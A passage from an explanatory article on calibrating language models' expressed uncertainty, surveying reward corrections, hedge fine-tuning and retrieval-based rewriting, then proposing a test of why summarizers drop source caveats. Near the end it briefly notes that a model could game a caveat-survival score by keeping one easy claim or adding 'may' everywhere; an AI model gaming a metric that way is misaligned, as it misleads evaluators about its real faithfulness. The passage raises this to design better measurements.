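| Score of the answer alone | Reward with stated confidence 0.9 | Reward with stated confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (better than average) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0 (worse than average) | −0.8 | 0.6 |

This method gives a model a higher reward for sounding confident about a good answer and doubtful about a bad one. It needs no answer key, but it relies on the reward model to score good answers above bad ones.

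The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions that it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.10 means a gap of ten percentage points.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| Standard PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 77.5% |
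| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| Adjusted reward scores | 0.046 | 77.0% |

The last three rows give the most useful comparison. All three training runs included prompts that asked for confidence, but the error was far lower when the reward accounted for whether that confidence was deserved. This is good evidence that rewards influence how confident a model sounds. Ratings of the models' conversational ability hardly changed, so the correction didn't seem to make them worse assistants.

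Preference training does not always worsen calibration. In the same table, standard PPO had a lower calibration error than instruction tuning alone, partly because accuracy rose. The corrections also helped little on school mathematics problems answered without any working. The Llama models were right only about 10% of the time on these problems, and the better correction reduced the error only from 0.88 to 0.80.

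### Teaching a model to hedge its own answers

Leng's models stated a number after each answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to put hedges in their sentences. They built the training data from the models' own answers:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Separate each answer into its claims.
3. For each claim, calculate the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
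4. Choose a hedge that matches that share, using research on how people interpret such words.
5. Add the hedge to the answer.

If six of the nine other answers don't contradict a claim, its confidence is 0.67 and the hedge is "likely". A value of 0.5 gives "possible", and anything above 0.9 gives "certain". The researchers skipped the step of separating answers into claims because almost every answer made only one. They then fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers to 5,654 questions.

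The faithfulness score compares how certain each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, the score was 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 with a prompt to express uncertainty. After training, it reached 0.73 with hedges added at the end of the answer and 0.78 with hedges woven into the sentence. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

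The prompt helped much less here than Belem's certainty instruction did, but the tasks are different. A model can hedge its own answer only by estimating how consistent its answers would be, whereas it can keep a source's hedge by reading the word "may" in the text it is rewriting.

Fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one processor, after 15 hours of preparing the data. Because so little training changed the model's habit of leaving out hedges, the habit is probably not a deep limit on what the model can write, though the result can't show where the habit came from.

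*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used rewards for a similar purpose. "Metacognitive" means that the feedback involves a model's judgment of its own performance. The model writes several answers to a question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The reward is higher when these scores match how consistent the answers are, and it also depends on correctness, calibration and format. Training then reinforces the answers that earned above-average rewards.

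The new element is a second judgment. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores will turn out to be close enough, and the program calculates

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the push by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of the scores were close enough. A model that predicted 80% gets a multiplier of 2, while one that predicted 0% gets 1.36. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so a model can't get one by correctly predicting that it did badly.

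Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Their trained model produces numbers, and a separate language model turns them into hedges. They separated the two steps partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases, which their measure of faithfulness wouldn't penalize. Human evaluators preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average.

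Another approach needs no retraining. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how confident an answer sounds to readers and correct that estimate using data on how often such answers are right. They then look up hedges that match the corrected estimate and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. On question answering, this improved calibration by up to 58%. A measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right improved by up to 66%.

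In both systems, a language model receives a text and a selection of suitable hedges, then adds the hedges to the text. Models can evidently hedge to different degrees when told explicitly how much to hedge.

### From the model's certainty to the source's

All four studies aim to match a model's expressed certainty to either the consistency or the accuracy of its answers. None aims to match it to the certainty of a source text. One of Yeh's three question sets involves reading a passage, but the target was still whether the answer was correct.

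The difference could cause errors in rewriting. Suppose a source says that a drug "may reduce pain", and a model summarizes it ten times, writing "The drug reduces pain" every time. Eikema's procedure would detect no contradictions, assign a confidence of 1 and select "certain". That word would accurately describe the consistency of the summaries but misrepresent the source. Training on such examples could make the model overstate certainty more than before.

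Leng's retraining method would be fairly easy to adapt. The training data would need pairs of sources that are identical except for a hedge, and matching pairs of summaries. The loss would be

−log σ(*R*(hedged source, hedged summary) − *R*(hedged source, plain summary)) − log σ(*R*(plain source, plain summary) − *R*(plain source, hedged summary)).

A reward model couldn't do well on this by favoring one style everywhere. If it always gave plain summaries two extra points, its loss would be 2.25, compared with 1.39 for a reward model with no preference. To get below 1.39, it would have to check whether the summary matches the source.

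Yeh's method could work similarly, with the source's expressed certainty replacing the estimate of whether the answer is right. Du et al. and Belem et al. also suggest rewards that penalize changes in certainty, and fine-tuning on faithful rewrites. An experiment of this kind would test the preference explanation more directly than any prompt change, especially if the researchers kept output length fixed.

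### A test that a builder can run

Someone building a summarizer can test their own system without waiting for that experiment, by trying two length budgets with each of two instructions. These four conditions are enough to show whether a lack of space or the low priority given to caveats causes most of the loss in that system.

A person should mark the caveats on the sources' claims in advance, labelling hedges and scope limits separately. The short budget should be the one the product uses. The long budget has to leave room for the main claims and all their caveats, which the builder can confirm by writing one such summary by hand. Both budgets need a minimum as well as a maximum, such as 35 to 40 words and 75 to 80, because models often write far less than a limit allows.

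One instruction asks only for a summary. The other adds a sentence such as "Keep each claim as certain as it is in the source, and keep any limits on whom it covers". The added sentence shouldn't ask for more detail or accuracy, since either could change the results in other ways. Every source is summarized under all four conditions at the same temperature.

The main score is the survival rate, which is the share of caveats the summary keeps, counting only caveats on claims it also keeps. The builder should also record how many claims the summary keeps and how many hedges the model adds to claims that had none. Without those counts, a model could score well by keeping only one easy claim or by adding "may" to every claim.

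The survival rates below are invented to show what different causes would look like.

| Pattern | Short, plain request | Short, keep caveats | Long, plain request | Long, keep caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of space | 40% | 45% | 85% | 90% |
| Low priority | 40% | 85% | 45% | 90% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Neither | 40% | 45% | 45% | 50% |

The effect of length is the average gain from the longer budget. If the model drops caveats because it lacks space, this effect is ((85 − 40) + (90 − 45))/2, or 45 points, while the instruction adds only 5. If it drops them because it gives them low priority, length adds 5 points and the instruction adds 45.

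In the "both" pattern, the instruction adds 10 points to short summaries and 40 to long ones. When the prompt asks for caveats, the model usually keeps them only if the summary has room. Changing only the prompt or only the length would give disappointing results, and a builder who tested the two changes separately might wrongly abandon both.

If space is the problem, the builder can raise the limit or add a separate field for caveats. The separate field is more useful as a fix than as a test of the cause, because it both gives caveats more space and prompts the model to write them, so either change could explain an improvement. Readers who look only at the main summary will still see "The drug reduces pain", so short hedges should stay in that sentence and the field should hold longer caveats, such as the size of the trial.

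If the model gives caveats low priority, the builder should instruct it to keep them, even at the current length. The builder should then check whether the new summary dropped a result or a side effect to make room. If neither the instruction nor a longer limit helps, the model may not recognize caveats, which the builder can test by asking it to label them in the source. If it labels them correctly but still drops them, the remaining options are to check each output against its source or train the model further. The scoring program could also be wrong, so a person should first read some of the summaries it marked as failures.

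Small differences in the table mean little without a large sample. With 100 caveats in each condition, a survival rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two conditions has a margin of about 14 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points takes about 1,600 caveats per condition, or somewhat fewer if each condition uses the same sources.

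The four conditions can't show whether the model learned to give caveats low priority from raters or from human writing. Repeating the plain request in several genres would provide some evidence. If the model drops hedges from a news story but keeps them in a summary for a medical journal, it is probably following the conventions of each genre. If it drops them equally often in both, even when there is room for them, a general preference for unhedged prose becomes more likely.
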